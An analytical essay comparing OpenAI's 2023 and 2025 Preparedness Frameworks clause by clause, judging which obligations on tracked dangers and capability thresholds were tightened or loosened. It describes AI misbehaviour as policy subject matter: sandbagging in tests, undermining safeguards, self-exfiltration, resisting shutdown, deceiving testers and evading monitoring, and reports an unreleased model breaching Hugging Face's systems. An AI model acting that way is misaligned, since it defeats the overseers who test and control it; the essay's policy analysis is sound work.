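# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 and 2025: which obligations became stricter and which became weaker

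## What are the two documents, and what makes an obligation stricter or weaker?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its most capable AI models for extreme dangers and for responding when a model turns out to be dangerous. These dangers include helping someone build a biological weapon and carrying out cyberattacks with little human guidance. OpenAI published the first version, labelled "Beta", on 18 December 2023 (the 2023 framework) and a rewritten Version 2 on 15 April 2025 (the 2025 framework).

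OpenAI borrowed from similar policies at other AI developers. It cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a parallel for the two internal reports OpenAI introduced in 2025, and credits Meta's framework for some of its thinking on which dangers to track. These are company policies rather than laws, although OpenAI (2026) has since applied relevant parts of its framework in a separate document about Californian and European legal requirements.

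OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. This was the first time one of its models had reached the top danger level. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported this as a rewrite already under way and described most of the document as dating back to 2023. Some clauses do date from then, but in 2025 OpenAI replaced the scoring system, the list of dangers and much of the procedure.

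### How the 2023 framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is 27 pages long and has three sections, followed by two example scenarios. The first section names four categories of danger (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy) and describes what a model at low, medium, high or critical risk could do in each. The second section is the Scorecard, a table of current risk levels that OpenAI promised to update frequently. The third section, on governance, contains the rules.

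Each risk category gets two scores. For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI tests the model without safeguards, including copies it has trained further for the misuse in question, to see the "worst known case". For the post-mitigation score, it runs the same tests with the safeguards in place. If the pre-mitigation score is high, OpenAI must harden its security to prevent theft of the model. OpenAI may release the model only if the post-mitigation score is medium or below, and may continue developing it only if that score is high or below.

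A Preparedness team runs the tests and writes a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body with expertise from across the company, assesses the evidence. Its Chair forwards the case with suggested next steps to OpenAI Leadership, defined as "the CEO or a person designated by them", which makes the decision. The Board of Directors oversees the process and may reverse a decision.

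OpenAI illustrated the sequence with an imaginary model that has just reached high risk in persuasion. The Preparedness team reports the new score, and the SAG Chair accepts the evidence. OpenAI must hold back the release until safeguards bring the score down to medium, and secure the model against likely thieves, in this case foreign disinformation groups. Leadership approves the plan, and the Board does not overrule it. Before release, an outside audit confirms the medium score, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

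### How the 2025 framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is shorter, at 21 pages, but has more parts. It has five numbered sections and three appendices, which contain a change log, the decision-making rules and a long set of example safeguards. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels. High now means a capability that would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", or roughly, one that makes a known kind of attack much easier or more likely. Critical means a capability that brings a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat "with no ready precedent".

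Under the 2025 framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 framework used the term "catastrophic risk", with the same dollar figure but only "many individuals" instead of thousands.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a result that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a danger level. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG can then find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower work such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed the threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the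 ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The SAG may recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose something else. As before, leadership makes the final decision. The Board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight, and the Board can still reverse the decision.

In the 2023 framework, "high" described a level of risk, which safeguards could lower, while in the 2025 framework "High" describes a capability. A model with that capability remains High however good its safeguards are, and OpenAI decides separately whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The nearest 2023 counterpart to a High capability is therefore a high *pre*-mitigation score. The 2023 framework forbade OpenAI to release a model with a high post-mitigation score, and the 2025 framework permits it to release a High model.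 These rules concern different measurements, so the contrast between them doesn't show that OpenAI lifted a ban.

### Taking an obligation apart

One sentence in a policy can change in several ways at once. OpenAI might promise more work while also giving itself more freedom to decide when the work is due. It helps to split each obligation into five parts and compare them one by one:

- What triggers it? This may be a capability level, a planned release, a forecast or a date.
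- What must OpenAI do once the trigger occurs?
- How binding is the verb? "Will" binds more than "may" or "strive to". A "will" that follows "if we deem" binds OpenAI only after OpenAI has decided that it should.
- Who judges whether OpenAI has complied?
- What evidence does OpenAI owe, and to whom?

OpenAI sometimes stated the same rule with verbs of different strength. In the 2023 framework's Scorecard section, it was "aiming to keep" post-mitigation risk at medium or below. In the governance section, it wrote that only models at medium or below "can be deployed". The second wording appears under the heading "Safety baselines", where OpenAI put its actual rules, so it is the fairer one to compare with the 2025 text.

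Six verdicts cover the possible results.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Tightened | The obligation applies sooner, demands more or leaves OpenAI less discretion |
| Loosened | The obligation applies later, demands less or leaves more discretion; this includes a duty that OpenAI dropped altogether |
| Vaguer | The obligation survives, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether OpenAI has met it |
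| Moved | OpenAI now handles the matter under another heading or in another policy |
| New | The 2023 framework had no counterpart |
| Unchanged | All five parts are the same, even if the wording differs a little |

The labels "moved" and "new" don't show whether the rules became stricter or weaker. A duty can become weaker when it moves to another policy, and a new provision may be a permission rather than a duty, which gives OpenAI more freedom than before. Sometimes one part of an obligation becomes stricter while another becomes weaker, such as when it has an earlier trigger but a weaker verb. Such an obligation needs two verdicts, because there is no common scale for comparing triggers with verbs.

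One provision that OpenAI barely changed makes a good test case. In the 2023 framework, leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", and the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it cannot hold up a decision by withholding or delaying its advice. In 2025, OpenAI kept this provision but removed the brackets around it, put "OpenAI" in front of "Leadership", and moved the clause from the account of the decision process to the end of a list of the SAG's responsibilities.

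The clause has no trigger, because it covers any decision. It requires no action, because it only says what leadership "can" do. Only the Board can undo the result, and both versions let it reverse a decision "where necessary". The clause also requires no evidence, so leadership doesn't have to give anyone a reason under it for going ahead without the SAG. All of this is the same in 2023 and 2025, so the verdict for this clause is "unchanged". OpenAI did rewrite the related duties to keep records and inform the Board, and those need separate verdicts.

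Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, graded the same clause using affordance theory, the study of what an object lets people do with it. They sorted the 2025 framework's provisions on a scale from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands". They graded the filibuster clause as "allows", which fits the reading above, but said that it allows risk evaluations to be bypassed. That seems to overstate the effect of this clause alone, because it frees leadership only from waiting for the SAG, and the duty to run the tests is in a different section.

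Coggins and colleagues' scale is also better suited to judging one text than to comparing two. They reserve "demands" for what nobody can work around, and they point out that a PDF file demands nothing in that sense, so no duty in the 2023 framework would be graded "demands". OpenAI could make a duty due a year earlier, or require twice the evidence for it, and the grade might well stay at "requests".

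### Two ways to misread a change

"Stronger" is ambiguous when applied to a threshold, which is the level of capability at which OpenAI's duties begin. Raising a threshold weakens the obligation, because a model has to be more dangerous before the duties apply, and lowering it makes the obligation stricter. With requirements, "stronger" does mean stricter. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. If the text of the new version bears that out, OpenAI did tighten that obligation.

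The other common mistake is to assume that every safeguard described in the 2025 framework is a promise. The 2025 framework contains far more detail about safeguards than the 2023 one, but most of it is in Appendix C, which fills six of the 21 pages and has the word "illustrative" in its title. OpenAI warns there that the safeguards are not a "definitive or comprehensive list" of what it will apply to a given launch. The tables of safeguards against misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) contain "possible examples" that OpenAI "could consider", so it could skip any one of them without breaking a promise.

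Security controls are a partial exception. The last part of the same appendix lists six groups of practices, from access management to independent audits, under the sentence "We will require the following practices for High capability models". The main text also cites this list as the standard that a High model must meet. OpenAI probably did commit itself to these practices, since a specific "will require" ought to outweigh a general disclaimer several pages earlier. But OpenAI could cite the disclaimer to argue otherwise, since the title of the appendix covers "controls" as well as safeguards.

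The 2023 framework has similar padding. Its sample Scorecard fills five pages with invented results, using "X%" in place of numbers, and does not commit OpenAI to running those particular tests.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, judged the new version's clarity separately from its strength as a commitment in his ailabwatch review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He found the 2025 text "clearly better" and its structure more sensible. But he objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance (how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works), and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

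### OpenAI's own list of changes

Appendix A of the 2025 framework is a change log with twelve items. It is the company's own account of how the two versions differ, and a useful check on anyone else's. The items cover:

1. the relationship among capabilities, risks and safeguards
2. the definitions of High and Critical, and the end of "low" and "medium"
3. five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track
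4. the revised list of Tracked Categories, the dangers that OpenAI must measure and prepare safeguards for
5. the new Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting capability thresholds
6. how testers draw out a model's full abilities
7. safeguard guidelines for each specific risk
8. the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report
9. how OpenAI establishes that a safeguard works
10. less priority for safety drills, the emergency rehearsals of 2023
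11. "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to what rival systems already pose
12. the governance process

The log is better evidence that OpenAI changed something than of whether the change made the framework stricter or weaker. Four of the twelve items begin with "clarify", and only the one on safety drills begins with a verb that indicates a reduction. One of the "clarify" items, on marginal risk, describes a provision that is new by the definitions above, because the 2023 framework has no rule for adjusting safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model.

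OpenAI's two accounts do not always match, either. According to the log, the company "establish[ed]" the Capabilities Report in 2025, but in its announcement the same day, OpenAI described Capabilities Reports as "formerly known as the 'Preparedness Scorecard'". Both accounts are partly right. The record of what a model can do without safeguards carries over from the Scorecard, but the post-mitigation score beside it does not.

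OpenAI did not present the log as complete, since it introduced the list with the words "Key changes include". For example, the 2023 framework required the Preparedness team to send a monthly report to the SAG, leadership and the Board. The 2025 framework has no counterpart to that report, and none of the log's twelve items mentions its removal.

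## Which dangers must OpenAI track?

Under both frameworks, most of OpenAI's duties apply only to listed dangers. OpenAI may also work on unlisted dangers, but neither framework sets a threshold at which one would block a release. When OpenAI takes a danger off the list, nearly all of its obligations on that danger end.

In 2023, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to act, acquire resources and improve itself without human direction. It also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks nobody had yet identified. In 2025, OpenAI reduced the Tracked Categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself). It also created five Research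 Categories.

The verdicts below cover only whether OpenAI must track a danger, not how capable a model must be before the duties begin.

| Danger | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Unchanged |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked | Unchanged |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked as part of model autonomy | Tracked in its own right | Moved |
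| Long-range autonomy | Tracked as part of model autonomy | Research Category | Loosened |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Tracked as part of model autonomy | Research Category | Loosened |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research Category | Loosened |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Moved and loosened |
| Sandbagging (underperforming in tests) | Not named | Research Category | New |
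| Undermining safeguards | Not named | Research Category | New |
| Unknown unknowns | Standing search | Periodic review of the list | Loosened |

OpenAI's commitment to track chemical weapons is weaker than the table suggests. OpenAI wrote in a 2025 footnote that it would prioritize biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. It could therefore rate a model for chemical weapons without running a chemical test.

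### What a Research Category requires

For each Research Category, OpenAI says it will develop threat models (accounts of how the harm could happen), work on better ways to measure the capability, and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It will also review the latest research "periodically", and the SAG will then consider whether to recommend changes to OpenAI's practices or to the framework.

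OpenAI does not have to test each new model for these capabilities, set danger levels for them, or delay a release because a model has them. Its promise to publish capability results for major releases covers only the Tracked Categories. Coggins and colleagues read the text the same way. On their scale, OpenAI "requests" research into models going rogue and into nuclear weapons, but not systematic evaluation of either.

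OpenAI also listed a "potential response" for each Research Category. If it finds sandbagging, for example, it would look for a testing method that overcomes the problem, or else assume a cautious upper bound for the model's real ability. Two of the responses use the word "require", and both apply once a model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category. The one for long-range autonomy calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. The other calls for safeguards that withstand any ability OpenAI has discovered to undermine them. These two might bind OpenAI in practice, but the label "potential" makes that uncertain.

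The difference from 2023 is clearest for self-replication. Under the 2023 framework, a model that could survive and copy itself "in the wild" with minimal instruction was a critical risk, and OpenAI had to stop developing it until safeguards brought the risk down. Under the 2025 framework, the potential response to a model that can replicate, resist shutdown and cause severe harm is to "convert" self-replication into a Tracked Category, so OpenAI would write the rule only after such a model existed.

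### Why nuclear weapons and autonomy moved

OpenAI argues that it can't study nuclear weapons properly because the expertise needed to build a working one is classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and tests those refusals, and it promised to consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk.

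This argument is reasonable for nuclear weapons but weaker for radiological ones. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs neither fissile material nor a secret design. OpenAI called radiological risks "related but distinct" and said that its nuclear work informs its efforts on them, but gave no separate reason for moving them.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the nuclear change because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats. He strongly disliked the change to autonomy. OpenAI had argued that its threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replication were "not yet sufficiently mature" for tracking. Mowshowitz replied that autonomy was emerging rapidly, and he pointed to that week's results from RepliBench, a new benchmark of self-replication skills, as a sign that models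 were already close.

Later events support Mowshowitz's view. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It warned that deception and unauthorized access would create "increasingly serious risk" as models gained abilities such as hacking. Those behaviours belong mostly to the Research Categories. But the breach also required hacking skill, which OpenAI did track, so it is hard to say whether autonomy thresholds would have made a difference.

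### How much harm counts

OpenAI made its definition of harm both clearer and looser when it replaced "many individuals" with "thousands" in 2025. An attack that killed 300 people would arguably have been catastrophic under the 2023 wording, but it would not count as severe harm under the 2025 wording unless it also gravely injured thousands or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also narrowed the kind of harm covered, from "severe harm or death", which could include harm that isn't physical, to "death or grave injury".

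OpenAI acknowledged that it was setting "a high bar" and said that its other safety work covers lesser harms. But the definition also has a bigger role than it did in 2023, when it described the focus of the document. In the 2025 version, it helps determine which dangers OpenAI tracks, and the safeguards have to minimize only the risk of harm on that scale.

### The five criteria, applied to persuasion

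The 2023 framework had no formal test for adding a category. OpenAI described its first list as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision, and expected the list to grow. In 2025 it introduced five criteria, all of which a danger must meet, and OpenAI itself judges whether it does. OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit them but didn't go through them one by one. Doing so gives a mixed result:

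1. Plausible: OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. In 2023 it described superhuman persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It didn't trace the path as far as deaths or dollars, but a model that could talk soldiers or officials into almost anything might well cause both. Persuasion probably passes.
2. Measurable: OpenAI must have tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Persuasion passes only in part, for reasons given below.
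3. Severe: there must be a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm. Persuasion at the level of an ordinary op-ed fails. Persuasion strong enough to make almost anyone act against their own interest, which was the 2023 definition of critical, seems to pass. Damage to democracy doesn't count by itself, because the definition covers only deaths, injuries and money.
4. Net new: the outcome must have been impossible with the tools of 2021, at the same scale, by the same people or for the same cost. Skilled human persuaders are nothing new, but OpenAI's worry in 2023 was that models could produce persuasive content at almost no cost. Persuasion passes on cost.
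5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people must feel the harm immediately, or there must be no feasible way to repair it. Most influence campaigns take time, and OpenAI can shut down accounts along the way. A war that started because of one would be beyond repair. Persuasion fails at the lower levels and might pass at the top.

OpenAI was still rating persuasion shortly before it dropped the category. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* records a Medium rating for that model before safeguards. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, seven weeks before the new framework, also lists persuasion as Medium for a system that researches questions on the web. Researchers elsewhere still measure it, including Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory, who include persuasion and manipulation among the five risks they assess. But a test of whether a model can write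 as persuasively as a columnist provides little evidence about whether it could swing a national election, and nobody could safely test that directly.

Mowshowitz thought that the fifth criterion was the only technical ground for excluding persuasion. He disputed that ground, arguing that people may be unable to stop or undo harmful persuasion once it starts, because the model will have persuaded them not to. A model at the critical level could presumably also convince its testers that it was below that level. But OpenAI wrote that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms", which suggests that severity was at least as important a reason for the exclusion.

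OpenAI seems to have been more lenient with self-improvement than with persuasion. It called the risk from self-improvement "potentially irremediable" and its consequences "hard-to-predict". Faster AI research doesn't kill anyone directly. The harm would come from what the improved models do next, and persuasion is indirect in much the same way. If potential irreversibility is enough for self-improvement, it is hard to see why extreme persuasion should fail on severity or irreversibility. A better reason to treat them differently is probably that coding and research tasks are easier to score than political influence.

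### The dispute over dropping persuasion

OpenAI also argued on practical grounds that other tools are better suited to handling persuasion risks. It said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cited its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for labelling the origin of digital content, and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California. It also pointed to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI" (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025).

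An anonymous outside safety researcher made a similar case in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article by Goldman and Kahn (2025). He thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more "amorphous and ambivalent" risk than weapons or hacking. The second point has some merit, because persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

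The 2023 rule bound OpenAI before release. Its substitutes are a ban on political campaigning, which binds OpenAI's customers, and investigations, which find misuse after it has begun. Under the 2025 framework, the persuasiveness of the imaginary model in OpenAI's 2023 example would no longer require the company to hold the model back or secure it against theft. The verdict is therefore "loosened" as well as "moved".

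Mowshowitz granted that OpenAI and society could deal with medium persuasion risks outside the framework, but he objected to dropping the higher levels. No content label or state law would help much against a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything, and he doubted that society could cope even with one as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", the 2023 description of high risk. He also argued that the point of a preparedness policy is to measure a danger long before it becomes a problem. This seems right regardless of how close models were to these levels in 2025. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a Research Category with little added burden.

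The critics whom Goldman and Kahn quoted had various complaints:

- Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people with low AI literacy, or people in authoritarian states. Some of this is an objection to having a policy only for mass harm, which was OpenAI's focus in 2023 as well.
- Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but offered no evidence about its motives.
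- Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were lowering the priority of risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The ratings give this some support, since persuasion had reached medium, the last level at which OpenAI could release a model without further safeguards. They don't show that any model was close to high.

Parts of the persuasion category survived in the 2025 framework. The 2023 version counted tests for deception and social engineering as part of persuasion, and one of its sample tests checked whether a model could talk employees into copying its weights (the files that make up the model). The 2025 version put social engineering in the definition of long-range autonomy, and deception in the definition of undermining safeguards. So OpenAI still studies models that manipulate people in order to escape control, but it no longer has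 to measure whether they can manipulate the public.

### The search for unknown dangers

In 2023, OpenAI called its list of tracked dangers "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to assess "continually" whether to add a category. It made the Preparedness team responsible for watching for new dangers and arguing for their inclusion. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI uses a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and outside experts, and it reviews the Tracked Categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". The framework no longer requires continual assessment, and it sets no schedule for the reviews and names no team to carry them out.

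Mowshowitz's broadest objection is that the five criteria exclude dangers nobody yet understands, because OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible and measurable. The 2023 framework treated unknown dangers as a category of their own. As he describes it, OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once such dangers become known. He thinks defending only against threats one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially when the threat is a model that can find its own way around obstacles.

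It is hard to see how anyone could test for an unknown danger or rate it "high". OpenAI's sample Scorecard in 2023 had a row for unknown unknowns, with an invented rating of "low", but the Scorecard it published for deep research had only the four named categories. OpenAI therefore lost little by giving up the rating. The search for unknown dangers was the useful part, and the Research Categories replace only some of it, because OpenAI can study a capability there only after identifying it.

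### Did the Frontier Governance Framework bring the dropped dangers back?

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy for Californian and European legal requirements. It covers four "systemic" risks: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. On paper, this restores coverage of every danger that OpenAI dropped or downgraded in 2025.

OpenAI has restored a category for manipulation, which it defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. This is close to the old persuasion category. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for manipulation, unlike for the other three risks, so a persuasive model would meet no defined threshold under this policy either. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but says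 it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It also repeats its 2025 position that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are in a similar position. The 2023 framework includes them under its CBRN heading, but the two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI's 2023 explanation for why it can't fully study nuclear weapons is almost the same as its 2025 one.

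The real improvement is in the coverage of loss of control. OpenAI wrote three tiers for autonomy, deception and the evasion of monitoring, which had no capability levels when they were Research Categories. At the second tier, for instance, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement, but outsiders can still compare a model against them.

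The new policy also sets the threshold for harm much lower, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The hypothetical attack that killed 300 people would count. But this has barely changed when OpenAI's duties begin, because the upper tiers for biological, chemical and cyber threats mostly reuse the 2025 wording of High and Critical.

None of this changed the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" for its approach to the most serious risks and which may use different definitions. But in the new policy, OpenAI accepted procedural duties that it did not have in 2025. It must assess at least once every 12 months whether the policy is still adequate, and publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days. If OpenAI removed manipulation from the new policy's list, as it removed persuasion from the Framework's,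 it would have to explain why in public.

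## How capable must a model be before the obligations begin?

For each danger OpenAI still tracks, its main duties begin when a model reaches the High level, and stricter ones begin at Critical. OpenAI rewrote nearly all of the definitions of these levels in 2025. It made its obligations stricter for cybersecurity by lowering most of the thresholds, but weakened those for AI self-improvement by raising the thresholds. Some of the changes for biological and chemical weapons made the obligations stricter, but more of them made the obligations weaker.

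In 2023, OpenAI described its thresholds as "speculative" and said it would keep refining them, so changing them broke no promise. The tables below compare the 2025 levels with their nearest 2023 counterparts, the pre-mitigation scores.

### Cybersecurity

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a "hardened" target has extra defences.

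| Clause | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: general test | None | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | New, and vague |
| High: finding flaws | Develops proofs-of-concept for "high-value exploits against hardened targets" without human help | Automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Tightened on which flaws count; loosened on what the model must do with them |
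| High: running an attack | Carries out a whole operation alone when "provided with a detailed strategy" | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Tightened on the target; vaguer on the plan |
| Critical: zero-day exploits | Develops them "across all software projects" without human help | Develops them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | Tightened |
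| Critical: novel attacks | Devises and carries out new strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | The same | Unchanged |

The change to the zero-day clause clearly makes the framework stricter. Any model that met the old clause would also meet the new one. But taken literally, the old clause would have excluded a model that could break into most operating systems and banking software because of one obscure program it couldn't break into. The new clause covers that model.

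Zvi Mowshowitz had asked for roughly this change in his 2023 review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which suggested replacing "all software projects" with "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of" them. In 2025 he nevertheless described the cybersecurity thresholds as reworded but essentially unchanged, which understates what OpenAI changed. Zach Stein-Perlman's review for ailabwatch called the new Critical threshold "extremely high", but a threshold can be very high and still be lower than before. OpenAI didn't say how many systems count as "many". When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in 2026, its evidence included new exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which is far short of "all software projects". Astra might still have met the other Critical clause, which is the same in both versions.

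The most important change at the High level is which flaws count. OpenAI explained in 2023 that it meant scarce, valuable exploits, such as one that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything, and not weaker ones that attackers could already buy cheaply. The 2025 wording, "operationally relevant", has no such exclusion. However, a proof-of-concept (a demonstration that an attack is possible) was enough in 2023, while the 2025 clause also requires the model to automate the exploitation.

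OpenAI also left the words about a "detailed strategy" out of the 2025 threshold. In 2023, a model counted as high even if a person had to write out the attack plan for it. In 2025, OpenAI didn't say whether a model that needs such a plan is automating the operation "end-to-end". If OpenAI decides that it isn't, this part of the threshold is higher than before.

Stein-Perlman found the new High threshold vague and objected to its reliance on "automating", because models might make human hackers far more effective long before replacing them. Mowshowitz had raised the same problem in 2023, when he imagined a GPT-5 that enabled many people of ordinary skill to carry out high-value exploits, but only with repeated human help. The 2023 definition of high would not have covered that model, because both of its clauses required the model to work without human intervention.

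The 2025 wording might cover a model that eases a shortage of skilled attackers without automating attacks. The general test is whether the model removes bottlenecks, and such a shortage is surely one. Automation is only an example, introduced by the word "including". But outsiders would struggle to tell when a model has "removed" a bottleneck, so this wording is stricter only if OpenAI interprets it to cover such models.

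### Biological and chemical weapons

| Clause | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: experts | Enables an expert to develop "a novel threat vector" | None | Loosened |
| High: novices | Enables anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat | Enables anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" to create a known threat | Essentially unchanged |
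| High: baseline | "Meaningfully improved assistance", compared with nothing in particular | Meaningful help beyond unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Tightened |
| Critical: experts | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat | The same | Unchanged |
| Critical: untrained people | Enables "anyone" to create a known threat | None | Loosened |
| Critical: automation | With the right equipment, makes a regulated or novel threat of any CBRN type without human help | The same, but only for biological threats | Loosened |

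The 2021 baseline stops the threshold from rising as AI tools improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of novices could make a known pathogen with the tools of 2021, 15% could with the AI models already on the market, and 17% could with OpenAI's new model. The new model adds twelve percentage points compared with 2021 but only two compared with the market, an increase that OpenAI could dismiss as no meaningful help. In 2023, OpenAI described a low-risk model as no more useful than "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines, and those resources change every year.

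Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI doesn't say whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to meet this threshold. In the example, readers therefore can't tell from the text whether 17% is enough.

In practice, OpenAI relies heavily on tests that don't measure this kind of help directly. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI applied the High threshold using four tests of laboratory skills, with passing scores based on how well experts do. On a virology test, the passing score was 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile achieves, and Astra scored 56%. That comparison doesn't involve novices or the tools of 2021. OpenAI also drew on earlier laboratory studies of how much its models help people, which are closer to what the definition describes. Astra passed three of the four tests, one of them only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and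 OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had "strengthened" the biological and chemical thresholds in 2025 and that the definitions now made more sense. He didn't go through the clauses, but his 2023 review suggests what he meant. He had called the old thresholds "a bit of a mess", and not obviously too strict or too lenient, because high and critical overlapped in two places:

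- A model that could help an expert develop a novel threat could probably also help a dedicated expert develop a highly dangerous one.
- The gap between people with an introductory course and "anyone" was small. Mowshowitz guessed that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of such a course in six months, with a digital textbook and GPT-4's help.

He concluded that the two capabilities in each pair belonged at the same level, whether that was high or critical.

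OpenAI removed both overlaps, so "strengthened" is fair if it means "better defined". It is mostly wrong as a claim about strictness, because only the 2021 baseline makes these thresholds stricter. OpenAI removed the first overlap by deleting the high-level clause, so a model that helps an expert create a new but fairly mild threat no longer triggers any obligations by doing so. It removed the second by deleting the critical-level clause, so a model that can guide a completely untrained person to a known weapon is now only High. In 2023, OpenAI had to reduce the risk before developing such a model further. Treating both halves of each pair as Critical would have removed the overlaps just as well.

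The deletion at the High level may have little practical effect, because a model that can help experts invent threats will probably also help novices make known ones. But it removed an early warning that OpenAI had given a good reason for including in 2023. OpenAI called a weak novel threat "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats", against which vaccines and other defences might not exist.

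The automation clause in the 2023 framework treated a model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a known nerve agent by itself as a critical risk. That model isn't Critical under the 2025 wording, because the clause now covers only "biological threats" and a nerve agent is a chemical weapon. A new and extremely dangerous chemical weapon could still count under the clause on experts.

### Autonomy and self-improvement

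| Clause | 2023 framework (model autonomy) | 2025 framework (AI self-improvement) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Completes open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks that are "a significant step" towards self-improvement | Has the impact of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Loosened and vaguer |
| Critical: survival | Can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction | None | Loosened |
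| Critical: escape | Can "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security" | None | Loosened |
| Critical: research | Conducts AI research "fully autonomously", such as finding a twofold gain in compute efficiency | Is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Loosened |
| Critical: speed | None | Produces a new generation of models in one fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | New |

A model self-exfiltrates when it copies itself out of the developer's computers. Replication is now in a Research Category, and no Tracked Category has a clause about escape. The old escape clause was flawed because it depended on "current prevailing security". OpenAI could have moved a model below the threshold by improving its own security, without making the model any less capable.

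In 2023, OpenAI's example of the High level was a model that could write a single pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that trains a new model to be better at editing code. Testers could give a model that task and see whether it succeeded. The 2025 definition instead uses the model's overall effect, so OpenAI has to estimate how much more its whole research staff achieves than it did in 2024.

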